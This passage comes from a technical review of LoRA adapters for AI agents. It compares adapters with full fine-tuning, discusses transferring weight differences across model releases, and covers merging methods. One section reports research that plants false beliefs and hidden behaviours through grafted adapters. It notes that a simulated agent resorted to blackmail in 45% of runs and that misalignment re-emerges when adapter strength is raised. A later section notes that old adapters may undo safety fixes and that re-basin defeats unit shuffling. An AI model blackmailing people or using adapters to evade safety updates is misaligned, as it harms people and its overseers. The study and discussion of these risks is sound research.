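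Liu and colleagues also tested SRPO on online shopping (64.7% success), household tasks (76.8%) and software repair (31.2%), but they report no adapter results for these tasks. The small deficit in mathematics may be due to SRPO's feedback, which grades every token instead of giving a single pass or fail. But one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the deficit could also be chance.

Two other comparisons used supervised fine-tuning. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained Qwen3 models on three public collections of tool-calling examples (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive) and scored them on whether they reproduced the correct call exactly. In *Behavior Quotient Learning for Low-Rank Adaptation of LLM Agents*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of successful agent runs. They scored them on whole tasks from AppWorld, where an agent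 operates simulated apps, and BrowseComp-Plus, where it searches a fixed set of documents to answer a difficult question. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model from the first study and a 9-billion-parameter model from the second.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM tool calls | 76.6% | 88.0% | 80.4% |
| ToolACE tool calls | 28.1% | 30.4% | 22.8% |
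| Glaive tool calls | 45.3% | 47.6% | 44.1% |
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 36.3% | 60.7% | 69.6% |
| AppWorld, challenge tasks | 23.0% | 45.1% | 49.6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, keyword search | 24.0% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, search by meaning | 44.7% | 46.0% | 49.3% |

The adapter beat full fine-tuning on all three tool-calling tests, partly because full fine-tuning did badly. On ToolACE and Glaive, full fine-tuning made the model worse than it was before training. Laskar and colleagues take this as a sign that adapters better preserve a model's existing knowledge. But they compared the two methods at only one model size and with one learning rate each, and a lower rate might have made full fine-tuning less harmful. They also tested only whether the model makes the right call, without running any tools or having the model handle the results.

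Full fine-tuning performed best in every comparison on the complete tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested two model sizes, and the ordinary adapter achieved 73% to 83% of the gain from full fine-tuning on AppWorld, but only 11% to 45% on BrowseComp-Plus.

Zhou and colleagues then closed most of this gap without raising the rank, using a method called BQ-LoRA. It gives less weight to recorded runs that would all change the model's decisions in the same way, so that repetitive examples don't outweigh rarer ones. When an update has too many independent directions to fit the adapter's rank, BQ-LoRA uses the approximation that best preserves both the model's decisions and the numbers in the weights. The resulting 9-billion-parameter model scored 68.5% and 53.0% on the two AppWorld sets and 32.7% and 51.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, beating full fine-tuning on everything except the normal AppWorld tasks.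 Since the rank was the same, the ordinary adapter's shortfall came mostly from how it learned, not from a lack of capacity.

### The case that procedures need full fine-tuning

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They wanted models that could follow a company's set procedure in conversation, such as taking an insurance claim from first contact to settlement. They drew three procedures as flowcharts, with 14 nodes each for travel booking and Zoom support and 55 for insurance claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote between 1,912 and 6,264 training conversations for each procedure by following paths through its flowchart. The trained models saw only these conversations and had to infer the procedure from them.

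Another copy of Claude then played the customer in 200 test conversations per model, and an AI judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. On travel booking, a fully fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 4.11 for carrying out the task correctly, while adapters at ranks 16, 32, 64 and 128 scored 2.50, 2.54, 2.44 and 2.10. The models with adapters reached the end of at least 95% of conversations, but often by skipping a decision or leaving out required information. On the other two procedures, Dennis and colleagues tested ranks 32 and 128 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Averaged over the five criteria, the adapters scored 0.8 to 0.9 points lower than full fine-tuning on Zoom support and 1.9 to 2.2 points lower on insurance claims.

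The ranking in these results is more reliable than the size of the gaps. When GPT-4.1 judged the same conversations, full fine-tuning still scored higher in every case, but the rank-32 adapter's deficit shrank from 0.90 to 0.22 points on Zoom support and from 2.17 to 0.85 on insurance claims.

The training set-up may also have favoured full fine-tuning. For the fully fine-tuned models, Dennis and colleagues kept the version with the lowest prediction error on conversations held back from training. They report training the travel adapters for 20 passes through the data and don't describe selecting a version this way, although the rank-32 adapter's error had begun to rise after the third pass. Training an adapter for too long would make it perform worse, and a higher rank would give it more room to memorise the training data, which fits the fall in scores at rank 128. Dennis and colleagues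 also tried only one learning rate for adapters. They folded every adapter into 16-bit weights before testing, but after such long training the updates were probably too large to be lost in rounding.

Dennis and colleagues blame the adapters' limited rank. They applied singular value decomposition to each matrix of the weight difference from full fine-tuning, which gives directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The best possible rank-r copy of the difference keeps the r strongest directions, and the share of the update's "energy" that it captures is

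(σ₁² + … + σ_r²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

where the bottom line includes every direction. On average, rank 128 captures 43% to 51% of the energy, and rank 16 captures 14% to 21%. Dennis and colleagues conclude that no choice of learning rate or training method could rescue an adapter, because even a perfect one would miss about half of the change.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the calculation only limits how closely an adapter can copy one particular update. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour. Adapter training searches for a solution within the adapter's rank, and that solution may be quite different from the full update.

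In the travel results, task success fell from 2.50 to 2.10 when the rank rose from 16 to 128, even though the maximum energy an adapter could capture rose from 17% to 43%. The work on BQ-LoRA also suggests that some parts of an update matter much more than others of the same size. When Zhou and colleagues removed the step that protects the model's decisions during compression, average scores fell by about 3.6 points. In a similar result, Sandha and colleagues found that training with rounding in place preserved a benefit that rounding after training mostly destroyed.

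Dennis and colleagues do not report two simple checks that would help clarify the role of rank. The first is to cut the fully fine-tuned update down to rank 128 and test how well that model follows the procedure. The second is to measure how much of the update's energy rank 128 captures on a task where adapters do match full fine-tuning. If it captures only half there too, the energy figure cannot explain why adapters fell behind on procedures.

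### Whether imitation explains the difference

The adapters that performed about as well as full fine-tuning on search and database tasks were trained with rewards, while those in the procedure study were trained on example conversations. Learning from examples may be harder for an adapter, because most of the information in an example conversation concerns wording. Only a few tokens determine whether the agent asks for a missing document or moves on to settlement, and supervised training gives them no extra weight.

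Prediction error in the procedure study fits this explanation. On held-out conversations, the rank-32 travel adapter had a lower error than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89), even though it was much worse at following the procedure. The adapter had enough capacity to model the text but still got the decisions wrong. A reward for completing the procedure correctly would have trained those decisions more directly.

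Laskar and colleagues found another sign that supervised training can teach a model patterns specific to its training data. The Glaive examples never require several tools at once, while more than half of the xLAM examples do. Supervised training on Glaive cut a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on xLAM from 68.1% to 43.5%. Reinforcement learning on the same data instead raised it to 72.8%. But this was an extreme case. Across 54 tests with training and test data from different collections, reinforcement learning came first in 29 and supervised training in 19, and the average difference between the two methods was under one point.

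But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because some adapters trained by imitation matched or beat full fine-tuning. The tool-calling adapters are one example, and BQ-LoRA, which learned from recorded runs on much longer tasks, is a stronger one. Model size and prior knowledge could also matter. Surge improved a trillion-parameter model at work it could already partly do, while Dennis and colleagues taught much smaller models procedures they could not have known beforehand.

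To separate these causes, a researcher could train the same model on the same agent task by imitation and by reinforcement learning, using both an adapter and full fine-tuning for each method, and tune the learning rate separately for all four combinations. None of these studies does this. For now, they suggest that an ordinary adapter trained by imitation may fall well short on long tasks, but there is only weak evidence that its rank is the cause.

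### Interference between reasoning and tool use

An agent reasons in ordinary language and writes tool calls in a strict format. Li and colleagues asked whether training the same weights on both makes a model worse at each. They trained one copy of a model only on reasoning tokens, another only on tool-call tokens and a third on both. They also built two hybrids, in which one model writes the reasoning and another writes the tool calls. With the untrained model, this made six versions, and each answered every question 50 times.

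For each question, they then solved six equations of the form

log(s / (1 − s)) = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + λ₁₂x₁₂ + λ₁₃x₁₃ + λ₂₃x₂₃

Here s is the share of correct answers from one version of the model. The first three x values are each 1 or 0, depending on whether that version has the base model's abilities, trained tool use and trained reasoning, respectively. The last three indicate which pairs of these share trained weights. The coefficient λ₂₃ measures the effect of sharing weights between tool use and reasoning, beyond the separate effect of each. It was negative for most questions, so joint training did worse than the two separate effects would predict.

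Li and colleagues explain this with gradients, the directions in which small changes to the weights would most improve the score. Gradients for reasoning pointed in similar directions across attempts, and so did gradients for tool use. But the two sets were almost at right angles, so a shared update has to compromise between them.

The angle alone is weak evidence of harm. When two gradients are at right angles, a small step that helps one skill leaves the other roughly unchanged. If the gradients are equally large, a shared step gives each skill about 71% of the progress it would get from a step of the same length taken for that skill alone. That would slow learning, but the skills would directly conflict only if the angle were wider than 90 degrees.

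The evidence for adapters is better when reasoning and tool use are trained separately. Li and colleagues propose DART, which uses one adapter for reasoning and another for tool calls, and switches between them when the model produces the marker that opens a call. Across seven question sets, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 39.9% with DART and 33.6% with standard joint training. DART's two rank-8 adapters had the same total rank as the single rank-16 adapter that had only matched full fine-tuning, so extra capacity can't explain the gain. DART also gave better answers when both systems received the same search results, which suggests that its reasoning had improved as well as its searching. The benefit was smaller on a newer 14-billion-parameter model, where the average over four question sets rose from 48.0% to 49.7%.

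This interference also occurs in full fine-tuning, since the joint training that DART beat on these questions updated every weight in the model.

A single adapter can also be a remedy. When Zhou and colleagues tested DART on their own tasks, both it and MoRAgent, an earlier method that uses separate adapters for reasoning, acting and summarising, beat an ordinary single adapter on every measure of success. But BQ-LoRA, also a single adapter, averaged about two points more than MoRAgent at both model sizes. It is also simpler to use, because a system with several adapters has to switch between them while the model is writing, which makes it harder for a company to serve many customers at once.

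### New ability or greater reliability

The model in Surge's experiment went from solving none of 66 tasks to solving five, but the base model's failed runs suggest that it already had much of the ability needed. In Surge's own test of the base model on DeepSWE, 83 runs failed. The median failed run still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 59% of the failed runs passed at least 80% of them. In 84% of the failed runs, the model hadn't broken anything that worked before.

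One task listed 20 requirements for an addition to a web framework. The base model built nearly all of it but put two functions in the wrong place, so 16 of the 137 tests failed and the whole task counted as a failure. The adapted model put both functions where specified and passed every test.

On tasks like this, making slightly fewer mistakes can look like a large gain in ability. A model with a 97% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements will meet all of them about 54% of the time. At 99% per requirement, it will meet all of them about 82% of the time.

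Mehta and colleagues also compared runs in which the base model failed and the adapted model succeeded. The base model tended to test only the cases its code already handled, or to check its work against a mistaken assumption. On one physics problem, it wrongly treated two dimensions as one and tested its solver on data made under the same assumption. The adapted model constructed a two-dimensional problem with a known exact answer and checked its work against that. Another task required a decompression program but provided no reference program to test against, so the adapted model first wrote a compressor to produce test files. None of Surge's training tasks involved such solvers or compressors, so the adapted model must have drawn its technical knowledge from the base model and gained the habit of checking its work properly from training.

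These comparisons come only from tasks on which the adapter helped, so they don't show how often the new habits appear or how often they fail. The near-miss figures cover only DeepSWE. On the later versions of Terminal-Bench, where the base model solved almost nothing, its failed attempts may have been much further from success.

Repeated attempts at each task would help to show whether the adapter added a new ability, but Surge reports only single attempts. A model that can solve a task one time in ten will probably fail a single attempt, but it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. The base model's score of 0 out of 66 on Terminal-Bench 4 is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 4%. If it could solve the five tasks that the adapted model solved, given enough attempts, the adapter made an existing ability more reliable. If it never solved them, the case for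 a new ability would be stronger. According to earlier research cited by Mehta and colleagues, much of the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks comes from increasing the probability of solutions the model could already produce.

When no one has published an adapter for a base model, its pass rate from single attempts can understate how close it is to having a skill. Partial scores on failed runs and success rates over many attempts better indicate what a modest amount of further training could bring out.

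Other adapters do have to add information that the base model lacks. An insurer's claims procedure is not in the base model, so an adapter for it must store at least the steps and the rules for choosing between them. Imitation can also teach a model to behave like an agent. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained rank-64 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter coding model on recorded runs of software repair. Before this training, the model responded to a bug report by writing a structured document about it. After training on 500 runs, it began by setting out to understand the problem, as an agent would. Under 1% of its opening responses included a command or edit after 1,000 runs, but about a third did after 2,000.

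Han could not tell whether these models had become better at repairing software, because models of this size solve only about 1% of such tasks. Han instead measured how well they predicted recorded runs held back from training, and their prediction error fell by up to 59%. Lower error may not mean better repairs, though, because the travel adapters in the procedure study predicted conversations better than the fully fine-tuned model but handled them worse.

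## Moving a fine-tuned change to a newer or different base model

Every agent adapter described so far ran on the base model it was trained for. When the base model's developer replaces it, the adapter's publisher can train a new adapter, as Apple tells its developers to do, or try to transfer the old change to the new model. If that works, people can keep using an add-on after the base model it was assessed with has been replaced.

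### Subtracting the old base

The simplest method is arithmetic on three sets of weights:

new tuned model = new base + (old tuned model − old base)

To move a fine-tuned change to a new base model, software subtracts each weight in the old base from its fine-tuned value and adds the difference to the same weight in the new base. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the old base and 0.53 after fine-tuning, the difference is +0.03. If that weight is 0.47 in the new base, it becomes 0.50. This requires no training or examples. An adapter file already holds the difference, so loading an old adapter with a new base does the same addition.

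Adding a fine-tuned change to a new base model can work when the developer made the new model by training the old one further. Most parts of the network then probably still do roughly the same job, so a change that helped the old model can help the new one. If the developer started again from random numbers, the weight in the same position may do something unrelated. If the new model has wider layers or more of them, the change and the new weights don't line up, and the software cannot add them.

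Researchers first used the method for chat. *Chat Vector* (2023) subtracted the weights of the Llama 2 base model from those of Meta's chat version and added the difference to a Llama 2 model further trained in another language. The resulting model could follow instructions in that language. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) and *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) did the same for reasoning. Developers of models for smaller languages still use chat vectors, as *EstLLM* (2026) did for Estonian, but the results vary. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.18% higher on average than the official model that supplied the difference, while a 30-billion-parameter model scored 2.55% lower.

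### Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of the method on successive releases in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They took the difference between Meta's base and instruction-tuned models for Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B base, then did the same from 3.1 to 3.0. Meta had tuned both versions itself, so each result can be compared with Meta's own instruction-tuned model of the same version. The tests cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), school science (ARC-Challenge), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following checkable instructions, such as a word limit (IFEval).

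| Model | IFEval | MATH | GSM8K | GPQA | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 19.3 | 56.6 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 base + difference from 3.0 | 83.3 | 29.9 | 79.8 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 as tuned by Meta | 80.5 | 50.3 | 86.5 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 17.3 | 55.6 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.0 base + difference from 3.1 | 76.6 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
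| Llama 3.0 as tuned by Meta | 76.6 | 28.8 | 81.1 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 82.4 |

Simple addition turned a model that mostly ignored instructions into one that followed them about as well as Meta's own version. The abstract highlights GPQA, where the upgraded Llama 3.1 gained 10.7 points and scored higher than Meta's version. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because the base model scored only 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Part of the gain is probably the model learning to answer in the expected form.

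The upgraded Llama 3.1 also scores within 1.3 points of Meta's tuned Llama 3.0 on every test except IFEval. On MATH, Meta's newer tuning brought a large improvement, and the difference transferred from Llama 3.0 delivered only about a third of that gain. So the transfer carried over what the old tuning had taught, but little of what Meta's newer tuning improved.

Moving a newer difference to an older base, which Lin and colleagues call backporting, was more useful. Llama 3.0 scored 44.7 on MATH with the newer difference and 28.8 with Meta's own tuning for that version.

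Some of the differences that Lin and colleagues moved to Llama 3.0 included the effects of reinforcement learning. These came from Tülu 3, an openly documented model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 using supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3 itself, reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score from 84.1 to 87.9. Including it in the differences moved to Llama 3.0 raised the score there from 81.1 to 85.1, so the gain carried over in full. On MATH, reinforcement learning added one point in Tülu 3 but lowered the score by half a point after the move.

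Agent adapters are usually added to a model that already follows instructions, and Lin and colleagues tested transfer between two such models. They trained Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on three languages and added each resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual knowledge test, scores rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. The Sinhala score fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 Instruct already outscored the version of Llama 3.0 trained on Sinhala. An old agent adapter could become redundant in the same way if the next base model has better agent skills of its own.

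### How closely related the models must be

To find out when the method fails, Lin and colleagues treated five snapshots from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B, as separate releases. The first three come from the long first stage of training on general web text, and the last two from a short second stage with more mathematics and science. They fine-tuned every snapshot on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added the resulting weight changes to other snapshots. The table gives GSM8K scores for three of the target snapshots.

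| Source of the added difference | End of stage 1 | Middle of stage 2 | End of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, 300,000 steps | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, 600,000 steps | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| End of stage 1 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Middle of stage 2 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| End of stage 2 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Moving the difference from one stage 2 neighbour to the other worked about as well as training. Differences from early in stage 1 badly damaged the later models, cutting the final one's score from 65.5 to below 20. Based on which transfers worked, Lin and colleagues conclude that the two bases should lie in a linearly connected region, meaning that any model on the straight line between their weights performs about as well as the ones at the ends.

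Closeness can't fully explain these results, though, because the distance between two models is the same in both directions. The difference from the end of stage 1 improved the final model by almost five points, while the difference from the final model didn't improve the one at the end of stage 1. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the receiving model. Fine-tuning also added much less late in training, with a gain of 10 points at the end of stage 2 compared with 36 at the end of stage 1. The later difference may mostly have drawn out mathematics learned during stage 2, which the earlier model lacked. If agent adapters also work largely by making existing abilities more reliable, as the near-misses in Surge's experiment suggest, they will only transfer to bases that have those abilities.

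A bad transfer can still be a good starting point for fine-tuning. The final model scored 19.6 with the earliest difference added, and fine-tuning it from there raised the score to 78.6. Fine-tuning the plain base reached 75.5. Someone with some training data therefore loses little by trying the old difference first.

Results for adapters are similarly mixed. Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*, moved old adapters to updated models and report scores comparable to those of newly trained adapters on seven datasets, from simple question answering to school mathematics. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached a Llama-3.1-8B adapter to several updated versions of the model and found that the outcome depended on the kind of update. An update and an old adapter can conflict, as the earlier example of a single weight shows. The developer's update lowered the weight from 0.50 to 0.47, and the adapter cancels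 that change by adding 0.03. If the task depended on the lower value, the adapter has undone the improvement. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) changes how the adapter is trained so that it copes better with later updates to its base.

### Re-basin for models trained separately

Plain addition can fail even when two models have the same shape and similar abilities, because their units can be in a different order. Swapping the fifth and ninth units of a layer, along with every weight leading into and out of them, does not change what the network computes. The order of the units is therefore arbitrary, and separate training runs will generally put similar units in different places. Plain addition then applies a change meant for one unit to whichever unit is in that position in the other model.

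Re-basin methods match the units of the two models before transferring the change. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) introduces TransFusion, a version for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers consist of several heads that work in parallel, and mixing units from different heads would break the layer. TransFusion therefore pairs whole heads first, by comparing the singular values of their weights, which don't depend on the order of the units. It then matches the units within each pair, reorders the weight difference accordingly and adds it to the new model, all without requiring any data.

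Rinaldi and colleagues tested it on two versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The versions shared a design but were trained on different data. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Task | New model alone | Plain addition | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.02% | −7.62 | +4.95 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.50% | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.42% | −5.39 | +1.10 |
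| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.97% | −22.00 | +3.64 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 55.00% | −8.29 | +6.50 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 50.69% | +0.23 | +5.96 |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 54.51% | −2.53 | +3.61 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 40.94% | −0.77 | +2.49 |

Matching the units turned losses into gains on nearly every task. It also protected the model's other abilities. On a separate set of images, plain addition of the house-number difference lowered the score by 16.45 points, compared with 0.48 for TransFusion. But the gains are small compared with those from fine-tuning. The original fine-tuned models scored well above 95% on satellite images, traffic signs and house numbers, so TransFusion recovered about a tenth of the possible improvement at best. Using ten labelled images per class to set how strongly each layer's change applies raised the gain on house numbers from under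 4 points to over 10.

### Cross-LoRA for different model families

Re-basin needs two models of the same shape. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to move adapters between models of different sizes from different developers in *Cross-LoRA*. For each pair of corresponding matrices, their software runs a singular value decomposition and keeps the 320 strongest directions from each matrix. It then finds the linear map that brings the old model's directions as close as possible to the new model's, and uses the aligned directions to project the adapter's change into the new model. A transfer took about six minutes on one graphics card.

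Xia and colleagues tried this on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using four multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2-2B's score rose from 71.4% to 75.2%, a relative gain of 5.26%. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 68.4% to 70.7% on the same test. But in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and test, the score changed by less than 0.4 points, including one small loss. The transferred adapters added about half a point on average.

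The paper describes this as comparable to training an adapter directly on the new model. That is roughly true, but only because direct training added so little, about 0.8 points on average. Where direct training did help, the transferred adapter usually failed to reproduce the gain. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense continuations, a directly trained adapter raised Llama's score by 4.4 points and the transferred one raised it by 0.1. When training adds little, even a method that barely changes the model will look comparable. A fair test of Cross-LoRA would use a skill that improves by ten or twenty points with direct training, as agent skills can.

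Aligning the main directions of two matrices also doesn't guarantee that those directions mean the same thing. Newer methods use the networks' responses to actual inputs. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, describe a change by its effect on the model's internal activity and look for a change to the new model that has the same effect. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) uses a small set of examples to align both the activity and the training signals, and beats earlier methods across models that differ in width, depth and original training. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a few labelled examples to drop the parts of the old change that would push the new model in the wrong direction. All three papers report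 gains over plain addition or earlier transfer methods on image and language benchmarks, but none reports a test on agents.

### Grafting beliefs from an early checkpoint

A change can also move between stages of the same model's training. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on a model that had been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions. They then added each adapter to the instruction-tuned version, which they call grafting. Most of the training material was invented documents, such as news articles and company reports, written to teach the model a false claim or a hidden behavior.

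Grafting transferred beliefs well but habits less reliably. On five false claims, the grafted version of Qwen3-14B scored 82 out of 100 for belief, compared with 93 when Nutter and colleagues trained the finished model directly. Grafting also reduced average capability far less, from 78.9 for the untouched model to 78.1, while direct training reduced it to 63.6. On a 100-point scale for how clearly the model showed the intended habit, grafting scored 7 points lower than direct training on Qwen3-14B and 32 points lower on Llama-3.3-70B.

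One adapter could work on many versions of a model. Nutter and colleagues trained an adapter on an early checkpoint of OLMo-3-32B to make the model favour animal welfare, then added it to eight later checkpoints on two separate branches of training. The effect appeared on both branches, though it was weaker than with direct training.

Grafting also changed how a model behaved as an agent. In a simulated scenario that gives an AI agent the chance to blackmail someone, a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model resorted to blackmail in 45% of runs after reinforcement learning. With a grafted difference from training on documents about good values, the rate was 0.2%. The graft changed what the agent was inclined to do, not how well it could work. Nutter and colleagues tested tool calling only to check that the model could still do it after the graft.

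They also trained adapters on conversations containing bad medical advice, which is known to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. Direct training produced misaligned answers 15.0% of the time. The grafted adapter produced them 0.13% of the time at its normal strength and 15.8% of the time when they tripled its effect, and the model remained coherent. In their tests, grafted adapters needed this extra strength only when the training data was conversational, and recorded agent runs have a similar format. An agent adapter that seems to do nothing when tested on a new model might therefore take effect if a user increases the scaling number.

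### The one test with tool use

In *Knowledge is Not Enough*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) moved a fine-tuned change for agentic tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ToolBench. ToolBench is a collection of more than 16,000 real online services in 50 categories, but another language model simulated their replies during training. The model sees only each service's name and has to remember how to call it, so the task is partly a memory test.

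The researchers began with the movies category. They used supervised training to teach the model what the movie services do, then reinforcement learning to teach it to complete requests with them. They subtracted the model's weights before reinforcement learning from its weights afterward. The difference should contain the skill without the facts about movies. For each of 20 other categories, they trained a fresh copy of the model on descriptions of that category's services and added the difference, with no further reinforcement learning.

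The average success rate over three runs rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, with gains in all 20 categories. In one example, a user asks to download a post from a private Instagram account and the service returns an error. The model without the skill difference invents tools, while the model with it handles the error sensibly. Recovering from errors is a central part of agent skill, so this is better evidence than a score for correctly formatted calls.

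The order of the steps mattered in a separate experiment on questions about long documents. Adding the skill difference after the model had learned the new facts gave 44.6% accuracy, while adding it before gave 36.5%. Teaching the new facts directly to the model that had been through reinforcement learning gave 30.3%, slightly worse than with no skill training at all. Running reinforcement learning on the new documents for 100 steps gave 46.2%, so transferring the skill provided most of the improvement that direct training would have. Tang and colleagues make no such comparison for tool use.

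Every transfer in this study was between copies of the same Qwen model with different facts added. The study shows that tool-use skill can survive changes to a model's knowledge, but it doesn't test transfer to a new release. The studies that transfer changes between different base models measure chat, mathematics, general knowledge, classification or multiple-choice answers. No study in this literature has moved a trained agent skill from one release to the next and measured how well the agent completes long tasks.

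Such a test could go either way. The gain from reinforcement learning on GSM8K carried over from Llama 3.1 to 3.0, and agent skill usually comes from reinforcement learning too. But small losses compound over a long task. If the move lowered an agent's reliability from 99% to 98% per step, its success rate on 50-step tasks would fall from about 61% to 36%, even though a test on single answers might show almost no loss.

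### Withdrawing or replacing a base model

When a developer withdraws a base model, the adapters made for it still work with every copy already downloaded. People who keep a copy may also be able to improve it with weight differences taken from its successors, since backporting made Llama 3.0 much better at mathematics than its developer had.

The effect of replacing a base model depends on where the new one came from. If the developer trained the old model a little further, perhaps to fix a safety problem, existing adapters may well work without changes, but the safety fix may not survive their use. An assessor of such an update should test it with the most widely used adapters from the previous version. This takes little effort, and each adapter should be tested at more than one strength, because a weak result at normal strength doesn't rule out a problem at other strengths.

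A developer could try to break old adapters by shuffling the units of the new release, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This would stop people who simply load the old file, but it would also break every harmless adapter. It probably wouldn't stop anyone who knows about re-basin, because after a modest update each unit still closely resembles its earlier version and is easy to match.

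Moving a fine-tuned change is much harder when the new model was trained from scratch or has a different shape. Methods that need no data have so far recovered only a small part of what fine-tuning adds. The other option is to train again, and *Heirloom* (2026) describes several ways to do this using the old tuned model as a teacher and synthetic examples in place of the original data. Someone who has only an agent adapter and its base could do something similar by recording the agent's successful runs and training the new model to imitate them, though imitation has weaknesses on long tasks. The original publisher, Surge, is in a better position because it still has its training tasks and the programs that score them, so it can run the same reinforcement learning on whatever model comes next.

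## Merging agent-tuned models with other models without training

Merging adds the weight differences from several fine-tuned models to the same base, giving one model skills that different publishers trained separately. It involves only arithmetic on the weights. Someone could download a coding agent from one research group and a tool-using agent from another, run a short script and publish the result as a new model. How well the new model works depends largely on how the script handles weights that fine-tuning changed in more than one agent.

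### Addition, TIES and DARE

The simplest method, task arithmetic, adds the differences together:

merged model = base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

Each τ is the weight difference of one agent, N is the number of agents, and λ is a scaling factor that the person merging them chooses. If λ is 1, every change is applied at full strength, and changes to the same weight add up. Three agents that each raised a weight by 0.03 would together raise it by 0.09, a larger change than any of them made in training. If λ is 1/N, the result is the plain average of the agents' weights. Both settings work badly when agents change a weight in opposite directions. If one agent raises a weight by 0.03 and another lowers it by 0.03, the changes cancel and the merged model keeps neither.

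TIES tries to resolve such conflicts. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) describes its three steps. The software first trims each difference, keeping only the largest changes (the top 20%, say) and setting the rest to zero. It then adds up the surviving changes to each weight and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages the changes with that sign and ignores the others. Suppose three agents change a weight by +0.05, +0.01 and −0.03, and all three changes survive trimming. The total is positive, so TIES averages 0.05 and 0.01 and raises the weight by 0.03. A plain average would raise it by only 0.01.

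DARE thins out each difference before the merge by setting a random fraction p of the changes to zero and dividing the rest by 1 − p. With p at 0.9, a change of 0.03 has a 90% chance of becoming zero and a 10% chance of becoming 0.3, so its expected value is still 0.03. Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of weighted inputs, so the effects of the dropped and enlarged changes roughly cancel. Thinning also makes the differences overlap less. If two agents changed every weight and each keeps a random tenth of its changes, both will have a change at only 1% of the weights. Ordinary addition or TIES then merges the thinned differences.

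To merge adapters this way, the software first multiplies each adapter's two thin matrices together. The sum of two rank-16 changes has a rank of at most 32, so the software can store the result of simple addition as an adapter. TIES and DARE set individual entries to zero, which usually destroys the low-rank structure, so their result is normally a full-sized model.

### A shared ancestor and matching shapes

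All these methods combine weights position by position, so they need models of the same shape, like the simple transfers in the previous section. The models should preferably also share a base, so that similar units are in the same places. Song and Zheng (2026) note in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent orderings of its units. But fine-tuning from a common base largely keeps each unit in its original role. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *ARM*, a study of merged agents, that the models need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into numbered tokens. Otherwise the same number could stand for different pieces of text.

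Song and Zheng also give a limit on the damage from averaging two models:

E(average) − ½(E₁ + E₂) ≤ (K/8) × D²

E₁ and E₂ are the two models' errors on some task, D is the distance between their weights, and K measures how sharply the error can curve as the weights change. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible added error, so two lightly tuned agents are a safer pair than two models that have each had months of further training. Even when the models are very close, the formula only guarantees an error near the average of the two, so merging a model that is good at a task with one that is bad at it could produce a model halfway between them.

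### Reinforced Agent Merging

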